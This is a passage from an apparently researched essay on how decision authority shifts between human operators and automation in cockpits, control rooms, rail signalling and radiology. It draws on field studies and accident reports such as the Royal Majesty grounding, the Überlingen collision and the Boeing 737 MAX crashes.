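Hutchins calls his account "somewhat stylized". It follows the procedures in an operations manual, and he left out extended examples from real flights because readers who don't fly would get lost in the detail. He says nearly all crews follow these procedures on every flight, but a reader learns more about how the system works than about how it fails.

In *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, Henriqson, van Winsen and colleagues (2011) observed flights, interviewed people and analysed 22 events in which the calculation of take-off speeds went wrong. They concluded that the information in the cockpit is always incomplete, that some steps require interpretation, and that people and equipment don't coordinate in one standard way. The controls meant to prevent failures were accurate but inadequate. This fits the MD-80 example, in which two pilots can correctly confirm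 that they have both set the wrong speed.

A NASA presentation on take-off calculations includes a flight on which the tail struck the runway after somebody entered the wrong weight. In one procedure it describes, the crew enters the weight in a portable device and copies the resulting speeds into the flight computer. The crew also enters a weight from the load sheet into the flight computer, which uses it to calculate rougher speeds. A large difference between the two sets of speeds is a useful warning if the two weights come from different sources, but if the crew copies one weight into both machines, the speeds will be similar even when that weight is wrong.

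In *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) argue that neither earlier paper adequately describes how a cockpit works. They recorded pilots thinking aloud, sat in on discussions after simulator tests, and showed pilots recordings of their own flying. They found that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement, in which one action leads to the next without much thought. These sequences were easiest to see in pilots who flew more than one type of aircraft, because a sequence learned in one cockpit could start in another where it was unsuitable.

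Hutchins could accept most of this, since he never claimed that markers and cards explained everything a pilot does. But his account doesn't cover one kind of error. Even with the card, the markers and the other pilot all in place, a pilot may still follow, out of habit, a routine from a different aircraft that nobody in the cockpit has chosen for this landing.

### What a mode is

The flight management system made computers a more active part of the cockpit. It can follow a route from take-off to landing once the pilots have entered it. Pilots control the system through modes, which are settings that determine the automation's targets and how it meets them. One mode might hold the rate of descent that a pilot has dialled in, while another holds the airspeed and lets the rate of descent vary. The most automatic modes follow a series of stored heights and speeds.

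The same action can have opposite effects in different modes. Hutchins considers a crew that air traffic control has told to descend faster. If they add thrust, the aircraft will descend faster in one common descent mode and more slowly in another. Extending the speed brakes, which increase drag, has the reverse effect in each mode. A row of abbreviations shows the pilots which mode is active, but not what that mode will do. They may have to look through two pages on another screen to find its target speeds and altitudes.

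Modes can also change without anyone asking, because the aircraft has reached a target height, because of an earlier entry, or to keep the speed safe. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give an example from a crash at Bangalore, India. That aircraft had three ways to start a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the computer keeps up speed by lowering the nose. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close he was. By their account, the crew found out what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

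The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 near Nagoya, Japan, drew more attention to mode confusion than any other accident, according to AeroSafety World (2008). The US Federal Aviation Administration said that conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash.

### Pilots and flight computers

Sarter and Woods studied how well ordinary pilots understand their flight computers, which accidents like these don't show. They used a survey, observations of training and an experiment, all involving the Boeing 737-300.

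The survey went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. About half of the pilots with less than 1,200 hours of airline experience on the aircraft reported not understanding some modes and features, compared with a quarter of those with more. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

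The pilots' descriptions are more informative than the percentages. Many concerned the mode that manages a whole descent. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, the aircraft was behind the computer's planned path. The computer made it descend at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The crew had chosen to descend, but the outdated altitude kept the descent from starting on time, and the software then determined how steep it would be.

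Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the basics, but even in the last sessions many had trouble with new or complicated tasks.

For the experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on non-routine questions and events.

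| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who did it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle, unprompted, when describing how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main mode displays during take-off | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode | 3 |
| Say what the computer does if the selected rate of climb is too steep | 9 |

Pilots had to disconnect the automatic throttle because, below 64 knots, it would push the levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. One of the four pilots who remembered to disconnect it thought this was the procedure but did not know the reason for it. During the approach, the experimenters also cut off the radio signal that guides the descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the instrument, because the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared. One pilot said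 afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Airliners have two pilots, but each pilot in this experiment flew with an instructor who was there to run the test. The experiment therefore measured what individuals knew, and Hutchins's work shows that a crew can do better than its members. But a second pilot helps only if at least one of the two knows the answer, so cross-checking is much better at catching slips than at filling a gap that most pilots share. If these 20 pilots were paired at random, neither pilot would have mentioned the automatic throttle in about 63% of the pairs.

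For a task soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a simpler mode that they could set quickly on a panel in front of them, while five of the six trainees programmed the computer. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when there was more time, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer and most of the trainees used the simpler mode. With practice, pilots had apparently learned to give the computer more or less to do depending on how busy they were. This is some evidence against the idea that people always hand over more to a machine as they get used to it.

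In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) used a full simulation of flights to study pilots of a newer aircraft, the Airbus A320. The pilots still made mode errors and were still surprised by the automation. Sarter and Woods thought there were now more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more by itself and its parts were more closely linked.

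Both research groups blamed the displays as well as the training. Hutchins's project built a graphical replacement for the mode panel, which showed in one place what the automation was doing and about to do, and compared it with the standard equipment of a Boeing 747-400 in a NASA simulator.

### Who holds the five decisions

Flight computers moved several decisions, some of them to the airline rather than the computer. Before a flight, for example, many airlines give their crews a number called the cost index, which sets how much extra fuel the computer will burn to save a minute. If flying faster would save five minutes and burn an extra 200 kilograms, or 40 kilograms per minute saved, the computer will choose the faster speed when the cost index is above 40 and the slower one when it is below. A pilot can change the number or enter a different speed. If she doesn't, the airline has decided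 how to trade time against fuel, as Google does for a driver who never opens the settings menu.

| Decision | MD-80 approach with cards and markers | Descent under the flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The airline for the destination, and air traffic control for many of the speeds | The same, with the airline's cost index also affecting the speed |
| Framing the options | Whoever compiled the speed cards | The designer, who decided which modes exist and what each one does |
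| Choosing | The crew, within narrow limits | The crew for the first mode, and the designer's rules for automatic changes to another |
| Carrying out | The crew | The flight computer |
| Checking or stopping | Both pilots, against the card and each other | Both pilots, if they notice, and the computer for some unsafe speeds |

The computer does most of the work, but it has less influence over the goal than its activity suggests. When it changes mode by itself, it is applying a rule that a designer wrote years earlier for that general kind of situation. The pilots may experience this as a disagreement with the computer, though it is closer to a disagreement with the absent designer.

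It is less clear whether the change amounts to authority drift. It resembles open delegation in that airlines bought the aircraft and trained their crews to use them, but many of these pilots could not say what they had given away, as someone delegating openly could. A pilot who understands a mode and selects it has delegated, but if the computer changes to a mode she doesn't know about, effective authority has moved without her knowledge, usually only until she notices. Sarter and Woods did not follow the same pilots over the years, so we can't tell from their work whether such episodes became more common.

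The designers did not determine everything either. The pointer for the target speed on some airspeed dials is about ten knots wide at its base. An engineer told Hutchins that nobody had specified this width. The pointer was drawn so that it would never cover more than one large mark on the scale. Pilots discovered that if the needle was touching any part of the pointer, the speed was within five knots of the target, so they could make their call-outs without arithmetic. Many newer cockpits have a moving strip of numbers instead of a dial. The strip shows the speed accurately, but pilots have to look straight at it, and it is harder to see how close they are to the slowest and fastest safe speeds. Many pilots told researchers that they were uncomfortable with the strips but could not say why. Their discomfort probably arose, as Hutchins suggests, because the designers had reproduced the dial's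 official function but lost some unofficial ones they had never known about.

### Limits that pilots know about

Some aircraft have flight-envelope protection, in which computers keep the aircraft within the speeds, angles and forces that its designers consider safe. In normal operation, the pilot of an Airbus A320 can't bank more steeply than 67 degrees however far she moves the stick, and if she pulls it all the way back, the computers stop the nose from rising far enough to stall the wing. Boeing gave pilots of the 777 more freedom. The controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

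Both manufacturers have reasonable arguments. With a firm limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull back as hard as possible without having to judge how close she is to a stall. But designers can't foresee every emergency, and it might sometimes be better to overstress the aircraft than to hit the hill. The limits also depend on sensors. If enough of these fail, an Airbus drops some of its protections and displays a message about the change.

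A firm limit takes away part of the pilot's formal authority, because she has no right to exceed it. The corresponding effective authority moves to the designer. The limit is in the manuals and pilots train with it, so this shift isn't drift. Pilots can plan around the limit, argue about it through their unions, or prefer an employer with different aircraft. Rules can also settle beforehand whether a crew should obey a controller or a machine when their instructions conflict, as happened before the collision at Überlingen.

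This openness depends on what pilots know. The 737-300 had a milder protection. If a pilot selected a climb or descent too steep for a safe speed, the computer switched to a mode that held the speed instead. The rule was not secret, yet 11 of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots could not say what the computer would do in a climb, and surveyed pilots often mentioned being surprised by the same mode change. For a pilot at the controls, a forgotten rule may work in much the same way as one she never heard of, though it is much more serious when pilots have not been told about the software, as in the first of the 737 MAX crashes.

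### Fewer pilots and AI assistants

Some manufacturers and researchers want to replace one of the two pilots with automation, at least for part of a flight. Much of what Hutchins described would then need a substitute. For instance, the altitude procedure is impossible with one pilot because it requires a second person to read the number from the window. Software could read it aloud, but if it takes the number from the computer where the pilot entered it, it will repeat any mistake the pilot made. To catch the mistake, the software would have to compare the entry with the controller's spoken instruction.

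A pilot alone would also need to be able to check the automation and take over from it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested what happens to skills that automation leaves unused in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2015), 16 airline pilots flew routine and non-routine flights. They could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They were worse at some of the thinking, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display. So the pilots had mainly kept the skills needed to carry out a decision, while some of those needed to check a computer's decisions had faded. The bakery owner who no longer investigated suppliers had the same difficulty.

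Research on AI assistants in the cockpit still mostly uses simulators and prototypes. In the experiment reported in *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, a person played the AI while researchers measured lone pilots' workload and situational awareness. This is a good way to learn how pilots would talk to a capable assistant, but it doesn't test whether software could be one. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a testbed for AI that would relieve military pilots when they have too much to do.

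*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a simulated surveillance mission at sea in which an automated pilot flew the aircraft with a human partner who was not a pilot. Flying over enemy ships damaged the aircraft. In one version, the human had to step in to steer around the ships, and in the other, the automated pilot avoided them by itself. The second version led to less damage and more predictable results, but the missions took longer.

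That extra time is a small example of a decision about goals. In the second version, the software's designers had largely decided before take-off how far out of its way the aircraft should go to avoid damage. A commander in a hurry might have accepted more risk. For the human partner to have that choice, the designers would have to let her change the margin during the flight, and she would need to know what she was giving up.

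## Field studies of control rooms

In a control room, people direct things they mostly cannot see, such as trains in tunnels or water in a reactor. They depend on screens, radios and alarms, and on colleagues watching other screens. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, review field research on control rooms. They report that in many of them each person has a strictly defined job, but the jobs affect one another from minute to minute, and in an emergency nobody has time to keep the others informed.

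Staff work around this largely by watching and overhearing one another. In some rooms, however, software makes some of the decisions, and staff cannot overhear how those decisions are made.

### Two people at one console

The sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied the control rooms of London Underground lines. In *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992), they took up the suggestion that many computer systems for cooperative work had failed because they did not fit how people ordinarily work. They recorded audio and video, observed staff and interviewed them. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of their 1991 paper, describes the Bakerloo Line control room, where two controllers worked with an information assistant and a trainee.

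A controller manages the gaps between trains to keep them on a paper timetable, which everyone in the room uses to define good service. An information assistant makes announcements to passengers. The two sit side by side in front of a diagram of the line, where lights mark the trains, and each has screens showing the platforms.

Suppose trains are due to leave a station at 12.00, 12.04, 12.08 and 12.12, and the 12.08 breaks down. If the controller holds the 12.04 for two minutes, the gaps of four and eight minutes become two gaps of six. He radios the driver to arrange this, and the assistant's job is to explain the delay to the passengers in the held train.

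The assistant overhears the controller's call to the driver, works out what it means for passengers and starts on the announcement without being asked, with very little conversation between the two. Heath and Luff call this surreptitious monitoring, because each follows the other's work while doing a different task. Controllers also make their work easy to follow by muttering numbers as they rework the timetable. Heath and colleagues add that staff word their radio calls to drivers so that others in the room can pick out what matters to them.

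So the assistant can act on a decision before anyone has announced it. This saves time but probably makes the decision harder to reverse. A controller who changes their mind half a minute later would have to correct what the passengers have already heard.

In one episode that AcaWiki describes, a controller was on the telephone and not attending to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to attract the controller's attention, without interrupting or taking over. Staff corrected each other indirectly like this to avoid intruding on each other's jobs. The assistant had no right to decide what the trains should do, but could influence which problem the controller considered next. A written log of the shift would probably have recorded only the controller's response.

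*Ghosts in the Network* (Rogers, 1992) compares the Underground staff with Hutchins's navigators, who reorganised their work without a plan. In a crisis, the controllers also divided up the work in new ways without explicitly recognising that their strategy had changed. But Rogers's own study, in a civil engineering office, shows how much this depends on people being able to see and hear one another. A drafter there spent half an hour resending drawings to a plotter on another floor because his screen showed that they had arrived. He then told the only colleague nearby about the fault and, without waiting for a reply, said he would restart a workstation. This would interrupt everyone connected to it, and those out of the room had no chance to object.

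### Keeping an airline to its schedule

In *Centers of Coordination*, Suchman (1997) treats an airline schedule as something staff have to bring about again for every flight, rather than just a description of what the planes will do. From 1989 to 1991, Suchman's team studied how two airlines serviced their planes at an airport on the west coast of the United States. The team concentrated on the Operations room, where a small group sat together and each member kept in touch with a different part of the airport.

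In one incident, a pilot on the ground radioed that another plane was at his gate and asked for instructions. The Flight Tracker, who clears arriving planes to enter their gates, checked video of the gate, a log of arrivals and departures, and a flight information display. The other plane should have left ten minutes earlier. When she looked at the video again, ground staff had pulled away its passenger stairs, so she told the pilot that the other plane should be leaving "momentarily".

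The transcript marks where she was looking during each phrase. She turned to the video pictures as the pilot said the word "gate", before he had told her what was wrong. She probably wouldn't remember this in an interview. The transcript also shows that she had to piece the answer together rather than look it up, because no single display showed both that the plane was late and that it was about to go.

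When a similar problem arose at gate seven, this time the Ramp Planner, who directs the work around parked planes, answered while the Flight Tracker was still looking up which plane was in the way. The Ramp Planner said it "should be pushin", meaning it was due to push back from the gate, and the Flight Tracker told the pilot much the same. The Flight Tracker had the formal authority to instruct the pilot, but the Ramp Planner's judgement determined the instruction. This isn't authority drift, because it happened once and both men knew who had supplied the answer. When the pilot then asked for ground power, the Flight Tracker guessed that the Ramp Planner was still listening, but asked to make sure.

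Suchman highlights the words "should" and "hopefully" in the Flight Tracker's reply about gate fourteen. Neither the schedule nor the removal of the stairs could make the plane leave. As Heath and colleagues explain, Suchman had already argued in a 1987 book that people use plans to organise their actions and interpret what others are doing, but that plans do not determine what people do.

Another case in Suchman's chapter has more to do with who sets the goals. When an airline's commuter flights moved to a new terminal, the planes had to reach their gates along a fairly narrow roadway. The airline rescheduled flights across its entire network to keep arrivals and departures from coinciding there. Staff at other airports then had to meet departure times that depended partly on the width of that roadway.

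### Operators who changed their alarms

Watching a screen in a control room can be active work. Luff and Heath (1999), in *Surveying the Scene*, found that staff in the Underground's camera rooms actively survey what is happening. Operators in nuclear power stations also alter the equipment they are watching.

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, 2000) reports field studies of operators at two plants with different control rooms, during normal running rather than emergencies. The panels were rarely quiet. An alarm may be lit because somebody is repairing a pump, for example. The main difficulty was therefore picking out the few signals that mattered from the many that didn't, rather than staying alert for a faint sign of trouble.

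The operators made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes and created signals of their own. One might leave a chart recorder's door open to make the recorder easy to spot in a row of similar ones, or change the threshold of an alarm. For example, an operator filling a tank to 70% could reset its alarm from the usual 90% to 68%, so that he could attend to something else and still stop the flow in time.

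This case doesn't fit the assumption that more automation means less human authority. The alarm now does some of the operator's monitoring, but he has decided what triggers it. For an hour or so, he has replaced the plant designers' definition of abnormal with one that suits his current task. The main risk is at the change of shift, when a colleague who doesn't know about the new threshold could misread the alarm.

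### Automatic route setting

Heath and Luff suggested giving the Underground an electronic timetable, and later perhaps an algorithm to predict the effects of changing it. In many British signalling centres, automatic route setting software also acts on its predictions. *Appropriate Automation of Rail Signalling Systems* (Balfe, 2010) applies the scale of levels of automation to signalling, and automatic route setting is towards the autonomous end.

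A signaller or the software gives a train a route by reserving a stretch of track, moving the points and clearing the signal. The software compares the timetable with the trains' positions and sets routes as trains approach. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with another. The software's most important decisions are therefore about the order of trains at junctions, which affects who arrives late.

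Suppose a late express and a stopping train are approaching the same junction. Sending the express first delays the stopping train by five minutes, while sending the stopping train first delays the express by another three. Software that weights all minutes equally will send the stopping train first, but if it counts the express's minutes double, it will send the express first, because the express's delay then counts as six minutes. A signaller who doesn't know the weighting can't predict which train the software will send first.

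She also needs to know early, because once the software has set a route and a train is close, cancelling the route can take a couple of minutes. The interlocking has to allow for the train being unable to stop. She is better off setting the route she wants before the software acts, or switching the automation off for that train or part of the area. She might do this when she knows something that isn't in the timetable, such as a fault a driver has just reported.

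| Decision | Underground line control | Signalling with automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The people who wrote the timetable | The people who wrote the timetable and those who chose the software's weights |
| Framing the options | The controller, with some prompting from the assistant | The software, unless the signaller thinks ahead of it |
| Choosing | The controller | The software, unless the signaller acts first |
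| Carrying out | Drivers and signal staff | The software for the routes, drivers for the trains |
| Checking or stopping | The controller and the assistant, who watch each other | The signaller for poor choices, the interlocking for conflicting routes |

Balfe, Wilson and colleagues (2012) interviewed ten signallers for *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control*. The signallers generally understood the automation poorly and found it hard to predict, but most had found ways to use it effectively because the software left them room to work around it. At the London Ambulance Service, computer-aided dispatch caused chaos until staff went back to paper. The official inquiry, which Heath and colleagues quote, warned against using a system as an operational "straight jacket" to force people to change how they work.

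For *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson watched experienced signallers in four centres for 90 minutes each. They sorted the signallers' activities into five categories and compared these with answers to a questionnaire about trust. Some signallers intervened much more than others, even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Signallers who intervened more also differed from those who intervened less in some aspects of trust. In laboratory studies, trust usually depends most on how reliable and competent the machine is, but here understanding the automation mattered most.

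Two signallers with the same rights and software have different effective authority if one overrules the software far more often. But the study can't establish that better understanding changes how much people intervene. Signallers who know why the software acts as it does may see less need to step in, but those who leave it alone may also have more time to learn how it behaves.

### Radiologists and AI alerts

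Radiologists interpret scans in a reading room, where AI can now put alerts on the screen. In *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, S. G. and Lyytinen (2025) applied Hutchins's approach to such rooms at a Midwestern hospital with 250 radiologists. Over 15 months, they spent more than 50 hours observing reading rooms in four specialties. They also conducted over 13 hours of long interviews and had shorter conversations with more than 20 radiologists.

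The AI tools issued alerts about which cases to read first and overlaid heatmaps on the images. A radiologist could therefore see the AI's output before examining the scan. One complained that the AI "flashes at my face" and that the reading was biased from the start. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis, but does so after the alert has suggested what to look for.

The tools were too erratic for anyone to rely on them completely. They could find something impressive and then miss an obvious fracture, and a senior radiologist compared them to "an unreliable narrator". This was harder to deal with in some tools than in others, depending largely on whether radiologists had another way to see the same result. The plotter on the *Palau* had a similar advantage when he took a bearing on a third landmark.

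Junior radiologists sometimes waited for the AI to validate a finding, or met objections for having trusted it. But one mentioned going back after missing something to see whether the AI had flagged it. An alert can catch a mistake if it comes after a junior's own reading, but may replace some of that reading if it comes first.

Senior radiologists worried that trainees would never learn to recognise patterns if the AI always showed them where to look. This is a harder problem than the bakery owner's loss of practice, because a trainee may never acquire the ability to check the AI. Effective authority could then pass to the AI as one generation of radiologists replaces another, even if no individual radiologist gives any up.

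The evidence for this is still thin. S. G. and Lyytinen report that novices were becoming more dependent on the tools, but they don't say how many did so or how often. If they divided their time evenly, they spent about twelve and a half of the 50 hours in each specialty. In a conference abstract, they describe the study as ongoing and argue that continually negotiating trust helps reduce automation bias. This is plausible, since radiologists who had seen the tools fail kept checking them, but to establish it the researchers would have to compare how often radiologists accepted the tools' mistakes.

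### The same room with a different machine

Close observation shows who acts first and who frames the options, and a recording can capture even a glance that influences a decision. But both cover only the shift that took place, with the equipment that was in the room.

Suppose a junior radiologist waits for the AI, sees its alert and reports a fracture. An observer beside her couldn't know whether she would have found it by herself a minute later or missed it. Predicting what she would do with better software would be equally hard. If the software missed only one fracture in a thousand, she might check much less, as one would expect from Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, or she might keep checking because her seniors insisted.

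Observers also have trouble interpreting inaction. When a signaller lets the software's choice stand, she may have considered it and agreed, or she may not have been paying attention. Glances, muttering and interruptions give researchers something to analyse, so published episodes may make people seem more active in their work than they usually are.

Suchman's team chose its airport partly because a new terminal was about to open, which let the researchers compare the same work in two settings. But the building, the technology and the routines changed together, so it would be difficult to say which of them caused a particular difference.

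Balfe, Sharples and Wilson avoided this problem in *Impact of automation* (2015) by using a simulator, where signallers controlled trains at three levels of automation. At the lowest level they routed every train themselves, while at the highest the software routed trains using the timetable. The signallers reported a lower workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level. One would expect this if the software was making more of the decisions, because the results would then depend less on the signaller.

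## Accident reports on shifts of control nobody announced

Researchers choose the level of automation before a signaller starts a simulator session, but accident investigators have to work out afterwards who or what was deciding, often from instruments that recorded more than the crew noticed. The grounding of a cruise ship, a collision between two airliners and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show three different ways that control can end up with someone or something other than the rules specify.

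### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

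At 12:52 on the first day, the cable connection at the satellite antenna on the bridge roof began to fail, and by 13:12 the signal was permanently lost. The GPS receiver chirped for one second and switched to dead reckoning, which ignores wind and current. An easterly wind was pushing the ship sideways by about half a mile an hour. Because the autopilot was now steering by estimated positions, it no longer corrected for this drift.

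Several safeguards should have revealed this. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if its result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both devices were now using the same compass and speed log, so their positions matched even though both were wrong. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a frozen position, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. Whoever installed the equipment had not connected the receiver's output for an external alarm. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the officers 40 minutes before the grounding.

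The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on the paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plotted positions had the same error. His other check was to ask about the buoys that mark the shipping lane into Boston.

| Time, 10 June | On the bridge | What was really there |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | The chief officer finds a buoy on the radar where he expects the first one | A buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the one he wanted |
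| 19:30 | He tells the master that they have passed the first buoy | Glare from the setting sun had kept him from identifying it by eye |
| 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights to the second officer, now on watch | The red lights were on Nantucket |
| 21:45 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy | He had not seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | Shoals |
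| 22:20 | The ship veers, and the second officer takes over the steering | The ship grounds five minutes later |

The master had formal authority throughout, and the officer on watch exercised it for him. Both kept the right to choose the course and the goal of reaching Boston. But the GPS supplied the position, the course that followed from it and nearly every check on it, and the NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". The chief officer had identified even the first buoy by where the GPS put the ship, so the buoy was not independent evidence of the ship's position.

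This may have been the end of a long authority drift. The ship had been in service for three years, and the NTSB thought the officers might have come to believe they no longer needed a second source of position because the GPS had been so reliable. Until February 1995 the signal had often dropped out for a few minutes, which made the map on the radar jump and usually set off the alarm. The company then moved the antenna to a better place, and these episodes became less common. The officers had learned to recognise bad data by the jumps and alarms, so they also had little reason to suspect a steady map.

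It is hard to say how much checking had declined, because nobody had recorded it in earlier years. Testimony isn't a very good substitute. The chief officer said he compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, they would have been about 14 miles apart at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems.

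Lützhöft and Dekker object that the investigators cited research showing that people monitor reliable machines poorly, but then attributed the accident largely to a lack of effort. They distinguish data that were available from data that an officer could observe in practice. For 34 hours the GPS screen showed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, but these were a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small display behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. An officer who went there to copy the position could do so without noticing the letters.

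This is convincing about the receiver but less so about the second buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to the second officer, reporting the buoy may have meant much the same as reporting that the ship had reached that point on its route. But the master had asked whether he had seen the buoy, which the GPS could not show, and a truthful reply would probably have sent the master to look for himself.

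The autopilot's manufacturer had foreseen part of the problem, warning in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed. As a remedy, it proposed automating the overseeing as well in the next stage of development.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and speaks a command to the pilots if a collision seems close. The two devices coordinate by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

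*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes. The controller was working alone at two screens because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial custom that management had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar. He was also trying to phone another airport about a delayed Airbus, but the telephone system didn't work. He noticed the converging aircraft about a minute too late to keep them properly apart.

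| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend, and the captain orders a descent before he has finished | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend", and the crew does so |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
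| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy with the Airbus and doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the instructions from TCAS and the controller conflicted. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain, an instructor in the right-hand seat, answered, "He is guiding us down."

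The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS had directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller had told only the Tupolev to move, and without TCAS the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS could reverse its commands, but only once the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were almost level with each other as they descended.

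The Tupolev's captain had the formal authority to decide, but the rules did not settle whether he should follow the controller or TCAS. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. A note in an ICAO volume of mainly technical specifications said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its commands when the two disagreed. The Tupolev's own manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. Russia's right-of-way rules told a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left to descend, and the Boeing was on the left.

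Simulator training with TCAS might have settled what the documents left unclear, but the Tupolev's pilots had never had any. The Boeing's pilots had, and their company's manual clearly prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS command. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the same position from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which gives these commands priority over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

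The reason for this choice was that the two aircraft's TCAS units can coordinate opposite manoeuvres almost immediately, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. As the BFU argued, the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply, because each crew is relying on what the other will do. In several ways TCAS has less information than a controller, since it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder and has no access to the controller's plans. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which decisions pass to the better-informed party, therefore doesn't cover this reason for deferring to a machine.

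The change was therefore the opposite of drift, because a published rule moved formal authority itself. It moved only part of that authority, since a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and may refuse it on safety grounds. Even before the accident, ICAO's rules ended the controller's responsibility for separating an aircraft once it left its clearance to follow TCAS. But he depended on the pilots to tell him when this happened, and that night he kept directing one aircraft without knowing that the other was following TCAS.

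### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Before both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. The software turned the horizontal tail to bring the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle while the flaps were in and the autopilot was off. It used only one of the two sensors at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation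 Administration (FAA).

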